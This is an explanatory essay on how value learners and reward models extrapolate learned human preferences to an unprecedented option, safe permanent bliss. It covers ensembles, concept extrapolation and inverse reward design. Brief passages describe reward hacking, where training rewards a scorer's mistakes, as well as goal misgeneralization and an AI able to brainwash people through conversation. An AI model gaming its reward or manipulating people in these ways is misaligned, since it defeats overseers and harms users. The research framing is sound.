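# Extrapolating Learned Human Preferences to Safe Permanent Bliss

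## An offer nobody has ever been able to choose

Value learning is the part of AI research that deals with machines that work out what people want and then act on it. The machine infers its goal from evidence about people, instead of having a designer write it in by hand. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, calls such a system a value learner. The approach is appealing because nobody has yet defined human values in a form that a computer could follow. Its drawback is that the evidence always comes from situations people have actually been in.

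That drawback is minor for most purposes, but it becomes serious when an option appears that no person has ever had, such as safe, perfect, permanent happiness. If an AI system ever became able to provide it, the system (or the people in charge of it) would have to judge whether anyone wants it using a record of human choices in which nobody could accept or refuse it.

### From evidence to a number

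A value learner can infer what economists call revealed preferences from people's real choices. It can also use stated preferences, which people report when someone asks them and the answer has no consequences. Ratings, in which a person scores a result, are similar to stated preferences. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), for instance, presents an algorithm that learns from people's ratings of robot tasks and treats each rating as a rank, not a measured amount.

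Out of this evidence the system builds a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much people want it. Engineers call a learned version a reward model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out how this works for current language models. A person sees two answers to the same question, say two suggestions for writing to a professor about a late assignment, one polite and one curt, and picks the better one. The usual model says that the chance of picking answer $a$ over answer $b$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

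$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

With no gap, each answer wins half the time. With a gap of 1, the better answer wins about 73 times in 100, and with a gap of 2, about 88 times. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. In general, no unique reward function achieves this. Some differences between reward functions are harmless, since adding ten to every reward leaves every gap the same, but functions can also agree on every recorded choice and disagree about a new option.

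Zeng and colleagues describe another model, for choices from a whole menu, and it shows more exactly what goes wrong with an option nobody has had:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi^0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{b}\pi^0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}$$

Here $\pi^0(a)$ is the chance that the person picks $a$ by default, $\beta$ sets how hard it is for reward to shift the person's choices away from the default, and the sum runs over all the options. The paper lists as a limitation that the modeller must know every option. Suppose the designer later adds permanent bliss. Its default chance, estimated from past choices, is zero because no one has ever been able to pick it. The formula multiplies by that zero, so it predicts that nobody chooses bliss whether its reward is a million or minus a million. On this model, the fact that people have never chosen permanent bliss is no evidence about whether they want it.

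A reward model computes rewards from features, and any description has features, so the model will produce a number even for a description of permanent bliss. That number may look like all its others, but nothing in the training distribution, the range of situations from which the data came, has tested it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes the same complaint about revealed preferences in general, which he says are reliable only for choices that people face in real life. His example is emergencies, which are rare but do happen, whereas nobody has ever been able to choose permanent bliss.

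### What exactly is on offer

From here on, "the offer" means a state of bliss with four properties. It is safe, so it involves no injury, illness or equipment failure. It is perfect, meaning that it feels as good as a state can feel and does not fade as the person gets used to it. It is permanent, meaning that it lasts as long as the person does and nobody can undo it once the person has accepted. Finally, it has never been available to anyone, though this is a historical fact that would no longer hold once somebody accepted.

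A person in permanent bliss may well drop their friends and their work. The definition of "safe" deliberately leaves open whether that counts as harm, because that is part of what the person has to decide.

The offer is new. People already have drugs, brain implants and endless television, and plenty of them say no, but each of these lacks at least one of the four properties, and usually more.

Drugs fail on safety first. Opioids such as morphine dull pain, but they also act on other parts of the brain and carry a risk of addiction. Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy ‘switch’ may offer non-addictive pain relief* (2026) describes an alternative, a gene therapy aimed only at pain signals, which has so far had only preclinical study. Even if it works perfectly, it will relieve pain without adding bliss.

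Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send pulses into a chosen region of the brain, is neither safe nor permanent. Khosravi (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders*, lists infections, faulty leads and, in a small number of patients, a relapse into depression when the battery ran down. Batteries last from seven months to several years, according to *Deep brain stimulation for the treatment of substance use disorders*, so anyone who wants the effect for life would need repeated replacements. The treatment is meant to relieve severe illness rather than produce bliss, and *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder* counts hypomania, an abnormally raised mood, among the complications. About 48% of patients with resistant depression respond in the long run. Gentler equipment is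 at an early stage. At the end of November, Scott (2026), in *Grey Matter unveils depression-fighting ultrasound helmet*, reported that a Toronto company was still preparing its device for a clinical trial.

The nearest thing to lifelong bliss is a genetic condition. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes someone who is insensitive to pain and has high levels of anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. A later study, *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, calls the patient's condition pain- and anxiety-free. This is still not perfect bliss, and because the patient inherited the condition, a value learner would find no choice there to learn from.

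Entertainment is fairly safe, but it is imperfect and it ends. Viewing is also flawed evidence of what people want, as Gorman and Armstrong (2022) illustrate with a simulation in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. A recommender picks one video a day out of 1,000. Each video has five numbers for things viewers care about, such as genre and characters, and five for tricks, such as cliff-hangers. Each viewer has matching numbers for tastes and weaknesses, and the closer the match, the more likely the viewer is to finish the video. A recommender that knew everything about its viewers and aimed only to keep them watching got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them at about −2.4 on a scale where doing something else counts as 0. A recommender that always picked the video the viewer would like best scored about +3, but viewers finished only about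 46% of its videos. Gorman and Armstrong put the weaknesses into the model themselves, so the simulation is not evidence of how common the effect is. It does show how a learner could go badly wrong by treating hours of viewing as a wish for more viewing.

When someone refuses heroin, a learner can infer only that the person preferred their current life to heroin as a package, including the overdoses, the tolerance and the police. The refusal doesn't show which part of the package decided it. Acceptance is no better as evidence, because someone who takes a drug on Saturday night may do so precisely because it will be over by Monday.

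The person's reasons are missing, and Sotala has a good historical example of how much they matter. American law used to hold that a landowner controlled everything above the land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress declared the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld that view, presumably because flights overhead took away very little of what owners cared about in owning land. A learner given only the preference "ownership extends upwards without limit" could not have predicted that judgement. Refusals of drugs raise the same problem, because people can make the same choice for different reasons. A refusal based on the damage no longer applies once the damage is gone, but a refusal based on the pleasure being unearned still applies to the offer.

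### When the instruments stop agreeing

A designer who has no choices to learn from will naturally ask people what they want or look for signs of regret. Stuart Armstrong, who built the video simulation with Rebecca Gorman, has argued that substituting one kind of evidence for another works in everyday life because choices, statements and regret agree in ordinary situations, though they may not elsewhere. A man who regrets buying a boat complains about it and does not buy a second one, so a learner would reach the same conclusion from any of the three.

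Armstrong compares the situation to a town with only two kinds of weather, bright sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature are separate quantities, but in this town they change together so consistently that any one of them is enough to identify the weather, and every instrument seems to measure the same thing. Then one day it rains. The barometer has dropped and the sky is grey, just as before snow, but the temperature is well above freezing. There is no answer to which instrument is right, because each had only ever measured its own quantity.

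Nobody has ever been able to choose safe permanent bliss, so a preference learner has no choices to learn from. It can use what people say about the offer, but it can't check those statements against their choices. Regret doesn't help either, because by definition a person in perfect bliss feels none, whether they had longed for the offer or had dreaded it and been talked into it. A learner that judges outcomes by how little people regret them would therefore approve the offer for everyone, without evidence about anyone.

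One objection is that idealised deliberators, given good conditions and all the time they need, could work out what people value and so settle the matter.

Armstrong's argument establishes that the measures can diverge, but does not by itself show by how much on any given option. They already diverge in choices as ordinary as which film to watch. Gorman and Armstrong recall that the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, used customers' DVD ratings, and that the company later found what customers watched, and whether they kept subscribing, more useful for its business. That finding does not settle whether viewing was also closer to what customers wanted. Gorman and Armstrong add that behaviour comes from preferences mixed with irrationality, so no amount of observed behaviour yields the preferences without further assumptions. These include assumptions about how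 preferences extend to new and unexpected situations, which a learner needs when it faces the offer.

Even preferences that look firmly settled have this problem. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks whether there is anything wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone one disagrees with. Hardly anyone thinks there is, but most people object to brainwashing. These two judgements have never conflicted, because no human being can overwhelm most others and rewrite their goals in ten minutes of talk. An AI system might be able to, and then the pleasant conversation would also be brainwashing. People's approval of the conversation depended on an assumption about what conversations can do. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) says that preferences depend on "our current understanding of the options". People's views of pleasure likewise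 depend on the pleasures they know, all of which end.

### Choosing, approving, benefiting

Some of the confusion about whether people want the offer comes from the word "want", which covers at least three questions: whether a person would choose the offer if it were available, whether they would approve of it on reflection, and whether it would be good for them. Gabriel describes three matching targets for an AI system. Revealed preferences are those a person shows through behaviour. Informed preferences are what the person would want if rational and informed, which is close to approval on reflection. Interest or well-being is what is objectively best for the person.

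IEAI (2026), a brief from a Munich institute for AI ethics, notes that most AI systems in wide use rest on the assumption that a system which follows people's preferences will also follow their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that assumption, along with the idea that reward functions can represent human preferences. For example, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that a person may click on a link without gaining anything from it or showing what they value.

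Sotala gives sharper examples. A drug addict may desire the drug and also desire not to desire it. In a test called "Less Is More", children see a tray of five treats and a tray of two, and know they will get the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway. A learner that went by their choices would infer that they prefer fewer treats. Wanting a thing and liking it also involve distinct processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other.

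People might accept the offer without approving of that choice, or approve of accepting it but still refuse. Someone in despair might accept at once but be appalled by the idea on any other day. Someone else might conclude after long thought that accepting is sensible, yet never be able to go through with it. A learner with data only on what people choose, or only on what they approve of, would get one of these two people wrong.

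Whether the offer would benefit people is a different sort of question. Some philosophers, Gabriel writes, hold that well-being consists only in how life feels, or only in getting what one desires. The most widespread accounts add goods such as health, autonomy and relationships with other people. All these accounts agree that a hot meal or a cured illness is good for someone, so nobody needs to choose between them in such cases. They disagree as much as they can about the offer. If only feeling counts, nothing could be better, but if autonomy and relationships count too, people who accept may lose a great deal. More data on what people do will not show which account is right because, as Gabriel says of AI ethics generally, facts about what people do or believe do not establish what ought to happen. What follows therefore concerns choosing and approving, and takes no position on benefit.

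Building or judging a value learner involves five steps, in a natural order. The first is to check what the learned reward function implies about the offer and whether anything in the data supports it. The second is to set a default that is safe while the answer is unknown, which matters more than usual because acceptance can't be reversed. The third is to ask people about the offer, at the right moment and in wording that doesn't suggest an answer. The fourth is to interpret their answers, allowing for the difference between what people say and what they choose, and for how poorly they predict their own feelings. The last is to try something close to the offer that participants can leave.

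## Checking what the learned preferences say about the offer

A designer can start by giving the reward model a description of the offer and reading the reward it outputs. That number may mean little, as a small example shows. Suppose a learner represents every life with two scores, $p$ for pleasure and $e$ for engagement with people and projects. Recorded scores run from 0 to 10, and the two are equal in every recorded life, because people have always got their pleasure from what they were engaged in. An ordinary life is at $(6, 6)$.

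### Three functions that fit equally well

At least three reward functions fit this record: $p$, $e$, and their average. Each gives an ordinary life a 6 and a slightly better life at $(7, 7)$ a 7, so each predicts that people will choose the better life about 73% of the time. No recorded choice favours one function over another, and more choices of the same kind wouldn't either. The reward function is therefore underdetermined, meaning that several candidates fit all the data equally well but disagree about a new option.

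Now add the offer, at $(30, 0)$. Pleasure is three times the highest on record, and the person has dropped everything else.

| Reward function | Ordinary life | Offer, no cap on pleasure | Offer, pleasure capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 6 | 30 | 10 |
| $e$ | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| $(p+e)/2$ | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| Average of the three | 6 | 15 | 5 |

A learner that maximises the average accepts the offer if there is no cap, because accepting scores 15 and refusing scores 6. With a cap at 10, pleasure above 10 adds nothing, so accepting scores only 5 and the learner refuses. The verdict changes at a cap of 12, but nobody on record has scored above 10, so the data fit a cap at 10, a cap at 14 and no cap equally well. The answer therefore depends on the shape of the function, which someone quite possibly chose without thinking about bliss.

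Functions more extreme than these three also fit the record, since anything of the form $wp + (1-w)e$ does, even with $w$ below 0 or above 1. Both $2p - e$ and $2e - p$ give an ordinary life 6, but the first gives the uncapped offer 60 and the second gives it −30. A designer could dismiss the second as absurd because it counts pleasure as a bad thing, but they would be relying on their own idea of what people are like.

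*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) shows more generally that, for a broad family of models, agreement on observed cases carries over to unseen ones only under structural assumptions that tie the two together. If the observed cases vary in only some directions, the data still determine the part of a concept that lies in those directions. In the example, the offer splits into $(15, 15)$ plus $(15, -15)$. The record provides some evidence about the first part, though 15 is already beyond its range. It provides none about the second, because nobody's pleasure has ever differed from their engagement.

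In real lives, pleasure and engagement sometimes differ, which helps to tell the functions apart. A fortnight alone on a beach probably scores higher on pleasure than on engagement, and the first months with a newborn often score the other way round. If people choose between lives at $(7, 5)$ and $(5, 7)$, the function $p$ predicts that 88 in 100 will take the first, $e$ predicts 12, and the average predicts 50. A few hundred such choices would be enough to distinguish the three functions.

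There is some evidence that a little variety in training greatly helps an agent learn the intended goal. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent must reach a coin, and in the standard version the coin is always at the far right. Agents trained on it tend to learn to run right, and they ignore a coin placed in the middle. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent later found coins anywhere in the level.

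Choices between a beach and a baby would only partly solve the problem, because they could show how much weight people put on each feature but not whether that weight still holds at a pleasure of 30. If the choices pointed to equal weights, the offer would be worth 15 without the cap and 5 with it, as before. If the capped and uncapped versions were the only candidates, the data would settle the matter when the weight on pleasure was below 0.2 (refuse either way) or above 0.6 (accept either way). Between those weights, the answer would depend on whether the cap applies.

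### What trained models do in practice

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models in an experiment much like the two-feature example. Each model read a list of one user's choices, in which a value always came paired with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always pick an assistant that avoided harm and wrote formally over one that pursued justice and wrote informally. The researchers then swapped the pairs and asked the model whether the user would pick harm avoidance in informal language or justice in formal language.

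The models went with the value only 30% of the time. Forty examples worked no better than five. Telling the models to go by the value raised the figure to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The user's choices fit both predictions, so neither is strictly an error, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. But these models leaned consistently one way, and the user's choices could not have produced that leaning. A learner facing the offer would probably have a leaning too, and more data of the same kind would not reveal it.

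The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) collects other measurements of how reward models perform on unfamiliar material. One model's accuracy in judging answers fell from 72.3% on familiar material to 65.69% after experimenters replaced some words in the answers with random ones. On two sets of unfamiliar mathematics problems, average performance fell by 11.8% and 24.9%.

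Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, tested a model that scores each step of a solution by the chance that it leads to a correct answer. They trained it without one set of geometry problems. Its errors centred on zero for familiar problems and were much larger for the geometry problems. When a weaker language model had to finish the solutions, the scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems. Overestimates are the worrying errors for an offer that nobody can undo.

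Reward models do not always do worse on unfamiliar material. *SoliReward* (2025) presents a reward model that judges generated video for faulty physics and deformed shapes. It scored 78.48% on held-out familiar clips and 80.08% on clips from other video generators. Those clips were new, but the standard for judging them was the same, since a hand with seven fingers is wrong whichever program drew it. With the offer, the standard itself is in doubt. All these researchers could also compare their results with correct answers, which nobody has for permanent bliss.

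### How a learner can tell that it is guessing

When there is no correct answer to check a reward model's score against, it still helps to know whether the score is a guess. One way to find out is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points and see whether they agree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 models for each of several tasks. On familiar summaries of online posts, the mid-sized models averaged about 69% accuracy, with a standard deviation under one point, so ordinary testing could hardly distinguish them. But when two models that had been through separate early training each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose differently more than half the time.

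Scores from different models need care to compare, because adding a constant to all of a model's rewards doesn't change its predictions. A 15 from one model may mean the same as a 3 from another. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by pushing the sum of each pair of rewards towards zero during training. In the two-feature example, the three functions already share a scale because they all give an ordinary life a score of 6.

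*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration, using a two-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with two levers. The first lever pays out half the time. An ensemble of models estimated the payout of both levers from training data that contained only pulls of the first. The models' estimates were close together for the first lever but far apart for the second, where the estimated uncertainty was about ten times larger.

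That warning does not settle what an agent should do. In the same demonstration, an agent that maximised its average payout tried the second lever briefly and then kept to whichever lever was better. An agent with a heavy penalty for uncertainty never tried the second lever, even when its payout was higher. The first strategy lost very little when the second lever was bad, because a bad pull used up only one of a hundred turns. Accepting the offer is permanent, so an agent could not try it briefly and then switch back.

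Bayesian methods express the uncertainty more directly. The learner keeps every candidate function and gives each one a weight, which it updates as data come in. For two candidates $f_1$ and $f_2$ and data $D$, the rule is

$$\frac{P(f_1 \mid D)}{P(f_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid f_1)}{P(D \mid f_2)} \times \frac{P(f_1)}{P(f_2)}$$

The middle fraction compares how well the two functions predict the data. In the two-feature example it equals 1, so the weights stay as the designer set them. Qiao and colleagues built a practical version that gives more weight to the ensemble members that best explain held-out results. This would not help here because all three functions explain the record equally well. Still, the method shows where the data leave the value uncertain. With equal weights and no cap, the standard deviation is zero for an ordinary life and about 12 for the offer.

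The learner can also ignore the rewards and measure how far the offer is from anything in the training data. It has to consider the features together, because a milder offer at $(9, 0)$ would pass a check on each score separately. People have scored 9 on the first feature and 0 on the second, but nobody has had a gap of 9 between the two scores.

Distance measures depend on the designer recording the right features. Neither $p$ nor $e$ describes whether the person can leave. A permanent version of an ordinary life would therefore be at $(6, 6)$, at zero distance from the data, although nobody has ever lived such a life.

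### Why the warning may not come

An ensemble gives a warning only if its members differ in the respect that matters. Suppose a designer trains twenty simple models, each with one weight for pleasure and one for engagement, and starts every weight at zero. Because the two features are always equal in the data, every training step changes both weights by the same amount. All twenty models end up with $(p+e)/2$ and score the offer at exactly 15, so they agree even though the data contain no evidence for that score.

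Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the models share. Suppose every model gives the offer 15. Its true value could be 15, or it could be −20 with every model off by 35. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, or extra assumptions.

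They also work out what happens when each model's error has a shared part $c$ and a private part $u$, all independent of one another. With $J$ models,

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The models' disagreement reflects only the private part of their errors. If the shared part has variance 4 and the private part has variance 1, the average error of five models has variance 4.2, and their disagreement is 0.8. Using fifty models reduces the variance of the average error only to 4.02. For a mathematics answer, the outside measure could be a proof checker. For the offer, the obvious candidate is what people say when asked, but their answers also contain errors.

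Shared errors turn up in real systems too. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did better than single models, and better still when the members had separate early training, but sometimes every member gave the same bad answer a high score. Language models trained against these ensembles wrote summaries that were too short when the target was factual accuracy and too long when it was quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result as it grows, with a shortfall that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. It adds that engineers often build all the members from one base model, and that these members converge on the same flawed preferences.

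Disagreement among reward models may also be a poor guide to error. Afrin and Shihab cite Gleave and Irving, who found that the uncertainty of an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to its errors.

Any of these methods can miss the offer's novelty because of how the offer is worded. In the bandit, the second lever came with its own label, which kept the ensemble from treating it as the first. A language-based reward model receives only a description, and every word in "a safe life of lasting happiness" appears thousands of times in its training text. But in that text, happiness meant the kind that people have, which comes and goes. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) shows that similarity in wording can mislead. After a robot had learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class, a language-similarity measure put a toothbrush close to the paintbrush and modelling clay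 far away. A designer can reduce the risk by describing the offer's properties ("cannot end", "sees no friends again") as well as naming it, but a detector that compares whole texts may still rate the description as ordinary.

Searching for high scores makes all of this worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training a language model on medical questions, with a checklist-based score as its reward. On questions unlike those in training, that score climbed to 72%. The score the researchers treated as the truth peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined as training began to reward the scorer's mistakes.

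Afrin and Shihab put a limit on the effect. If a system picks the highest-scoring of $K$ options, and the ensemble's average error has no constant bias and variance $v$, the winner's score exceeds its true value by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average. With $v = 1$, that is about 3 points for a hundred options and 5.3 for a million, nearly the value of an ordinary life. The formula assumes that errors on all the options have a similar limited spread. This favors the learner, because errors are likely to be largest on the offer. If the offer comes top of a long search, its high score is weaker evidence than the same score for an option someone picked in advance.

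### Keeping both meanings

Armstrong and Gorman have worked on a more ambitious response than a warning. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "model splintering" for what happened in Armstrong's two-weather town when it rained. The features behind a concept stop occurring together, and the concept no longer applies as it did. Death, for example, used to mean that the heart had stopped, until surgeons learned to stop a heart and start it again. A police robot with the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for murder. When the concept is a goal or a value, the paper calls this "value splintering". Concept extrapolation repairs a splintered concept by extending it to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

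Permanent bliss would splinter the concept of a good life in this way, because pleasure and engagement would no longer go together. A splintered concept can have one clear successor or several. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong gives the example of temperature, which has survived both as a quantity in physics and as the feeling of being hot or cold. "A good life" may well have more than one successor too.

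The method has three steps. The learner detects that features that used to occur together no longer do, builds a candidate goal for each, and keeps the candidates until there is a way to choose between them. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, from Armstrong's company Aligned AI, tests the first two steps. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces always have "SAD". A second, unlabelled set includes some pictures in which the face and the word conflict. The program must learn two classifiers from these pictures, one for faces and one for words.

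*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced an earlier method that trains one model with several outputs and pushes those outputs to differ on the unlabelled data. According to the paper, standard methods can be expected to fail when two features coincide completely, and the ensemble methods tested gave no further benefit. The several-output method works best when about half the unlabelled pictures are conflicting. Aligned AI's method reached 92.5% accuracy with one conflicting picture in ten, on a test where mostly random behaviour can score 75%.

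In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) then applied the idea to the coin game. They trained an agent with the coin always at the right and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. A crude program that always headed right reached the coin 55.50% of the time, and the standard agent 59.13%. The new agent first explored 50 of the changed levels without reward and worked out two candidate goals, "get the coin" and "go right". When it maximised the average of the two, it reached the coin 65.42% of the time. When a person looked at one picture for each goal and pointed to the correct one, the figure rose to 71.70%.

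This is encouraging, but the gains are modest and the algorithm is proprietary. The averaging agent also had a compromise between the two goals available, since an agent can fetch the coin and then go right. The offer allows no such compromise, because someone who accepts it at $(30, 0)$ cannot then go back for the engagement.

Armstrong suggests in the interview that a learner could be conservative, perhaps by adding up the logarithms of the candidate rewards, so that a very high score on one cannot easily offset a very low score on another. He calls this a placeholder for a full method, and the two-feature example shows why it needs more work. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the zero for engagement alone rules out the offer, however good it feels. A designer might avoid the infinity by adding 1 to each reward before taking logarithms. Without a cap, the offer then scores $\ln 31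 + \ln 1 + \ln 16 \approx 6.2$ and an ordinary life scores $3\ln 7 \approx 5.8$, so the learner now accepts the offer it would have rejected.

To handle the offer, concept extrapolation would need examples in which pleasure and engagement don't occur together. The examples could be unlabelled, and Aligned AI hopes that one, perhaps imagined, will eventually be enough. Descriptions of permanent bliss might therefore work if they were accurate enough to show everything that separates. Somebody would also have to decide which separations matter. Armstrong gives the example of a picture with one digit above another. People see two features, but every curve of every digit is also a feature, and which features separate depends on the new pictures the program is given. Permanent bliss could separate pleasure from engagement, but also from choice, change, memory and being useful to anybody. Armstrong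 thinks no theory shows that the method must succeed or must fail, and that the question is mostly experimental.

### Going by what the person was trying to do

Amin and colleagues' system, GIFT, instead leaves the learned reward function alone and translates each new situation into a familiar one. A language model compares the movements a person preferred with those they didn't, and writes down the apparent intent, such as "pack art supplies". It then decides which known object plays the same part as each new object under that intent, or labels the new object a "distractor" if it's irrelevant. For example, it treats modelling clay as a paintbrush, and the old reward function scores the scene as if it contained one.

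They tested this on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, by checking how often the system correctly predicted which of two movements the person would prefer. Its predictions were about 7% better than the next best method's for carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill, and about 20% better for packing a backpack and filling a drawer. It also worked on a physical robot arm.

For the offer, the difficulty moves from the reward to the intent. In the two-feature record, "this person wants to feel good" and "this person wants to be involved in things" explain every choice equally well. The language model will write one of them first, based on its general knowledge. GIFT used GPT-4o, which followed the underlying value 25% of the time when Ashkinaze and colleagues tested it. The comparison is rough because GIFT's demonstrations gave the model more information than a record in which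 two features coincide perfectly.

Translating the offer into familiar terms can also introduce error. Amin and colleagues prove that, if the reward changes smoothly with similarity, the error from replacing a situation $s'$ with a familiar situation $s$ is at most $L(1 - K(s, s'))$, where $K$ is their similarity under the intent, from 0 to 1, and $L$ is how fast the reward can change. For clay and a paintbrush, the similarity is high and the limit is tight. For permanent bliss, the nearest familiar thing might be a long holiday or a morphine drip. Neither is very close, so the error could be large. The working version either matches each new object to a known one or treats it as a distractor, with no degrees of similarity. It would wrongly treat the offer as a holiday, a dose of morphine or something with no bearing on what the person wants.

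Amin and colleagues say that their system cannot yet estimate its own confidence or abstain when that confidence is low, and propose that later versions ask the user more questions. The system would need that ability to handle the offer. Its translation step would also need to be able to return the result that no life anyone has lived is close enough to stand in for the one being offered.

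## Choosing a cautious default

Even if a learner establishes that no recorded life is close enough to stand in for the offer, it still has to act once the offer becomes available. Until someone asks the people concerned, it can either withhold the offer or accept it on their behalf. Either choice could be a mistake, but a learner that wrongly withholds bliss can provide it later, whereas nobody can undo bliss that it wrongly provides.

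For that reason, waiting can be the better choice even for a learner that maximises average value. Take the two-feature example with no cap on pleasure and equal weights on $p$, $e$ and their average. Accepting the offer at $(30, 0)$ is worth 15 on average. Now suppose waiting would reveal which function is right. The learner would then accept if $p$ is right, for a value of 30, or if the average is right, for 15, but would keep the ordinary life if $e$ is right, for 6. The mean is 17, so waiting is better if the delay loses less than 2 points. If no more evidence is coming, waiting has no advantage and the learner accepts at once. Researchers have designed several rules that could stop it from accepting even then.

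### Reading the designer's reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function for the terrain she expects, and it works well on her training maps, but she doesn't think of lava. When the robot encounters lava, the function returns an arbitrary number, so the robot may drive straight in.

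Their remedy is for the robot to treat Alice's function as evidence about what she wanted on the maps she had in mind. This requires a model of how she writes reward functions. She makes mistakes, but she tends to write functions that produce good behaviour in training:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(k\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}\right)$$

Here $w^*$ is the list of weights Alice really has in mind for the features, and $\tilde{w}$ is the list she wrote down. The list $\tilde{\phi}$ gives the average values of the features, such as how much dirt and grass the robot crosses, on the route it takes in training when it follows $\tilde{w}$. The product $w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}$ therefore measures how good that route is by Alice's real standards. The number $k$ sets how competent the robot assumes she is. At $k = 0$ she writes functions at random, and as $k$ grows she becomes more likely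 to write one of the best.

Bayes' rule turns this around to give the posterior, which is how strongly the robot should believe in each candidate $w$ after reading Alice's function:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(k\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}\right)}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the prior, the robot's belief before it read the function. $Z(w)$ sums the numerator over all the functions Alice could have written, so that a candidate can't become probable merely by giving every route a high reward. Computing $Z$ exactly takes far too long, because the robot must plan a route for every term. One of the approximations amounts to inferring Alice's goals as if the robot had watched her demonstrate the route $k$ times.

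No training route crosses lava, whichever function Alice writes, so the lava entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is always zero. A candidate with a weight of −100 on lava fits exactly as well as one with +100, so the robot learns nothing about lava from Alice's function.

Likewise, in the case of the offer, if a designer writes "maximise pleasure" and tests the learner only on recorded lives, the learner should keep $p$, $e$ and their average as candidates, even though the instruction literally means $p$.

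Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a grid where the robot moves one cell at a time. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared how often a robot that took Alice's function literally and one that used the posterior and planned cautiously ran into lava.

In the simplest of the four conditions, the robot could detect lava, but Alice had tested her function only where there was none. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. In the last two, the robot had no terrain detectors and saw only 50 numbers for each cell. In one of these, Alice fitted a reward directly to the numbers, using 1,000 examples of each familiar terrain. In the other, she trained a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target, and attached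 rewards to its labels.

The cautious robot ran into lava less often than the literal one, and avoided it reliably when it had simple terrain detectors. The classifier condition was much harder for both robots. The classifier had to label every lava cell as dirt, grass or target, so it was fairly likely to label at least one as the target.

The two-sensor condition is the closest to the offer. When the sensors disagreed, the cautious robot headed for a target that both recognised. In the two-feature example, the equivalent is to choose a life at $(7, 7)$, which all the candidates rate above an ordinary life, over one at $(30, 0)$, on which they disagree.

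The method works only if the prior includes something close to the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model of Alice's mistakes and rewards that were simple weighted sums, and they list both as limitations. If a designer leaves out every candidate that values engagement, no evidence can give those candidates any weight in the posterior.

### Planning for the worst case

A posterior doesn't make a robot cautious by itself. If the robot maximises average reward, it behaves exactly as if the average weights were certain, and the uncertainty has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used pessimism, which means choosing the option whose worst plausible value is highest. Their robot draws a set of candidate weights from the posterior and picks the route $\xi$, with features $\phi(\xi)$, that solves

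$$\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w}\ w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

The worst case the learner finds is only as bad as the worst candidate it has drawn. Suppose $e$ has a posterior probability of 0.1 and the learner draws ten candidates. The chance that none of them is $e$ is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If so, the lowest value the learner finds for the offer is at least 15, and it accepts. With fifty draws, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Anyone who sets up such a learner for a permanent decision should therefore make sure it checks unlikely candidates too.

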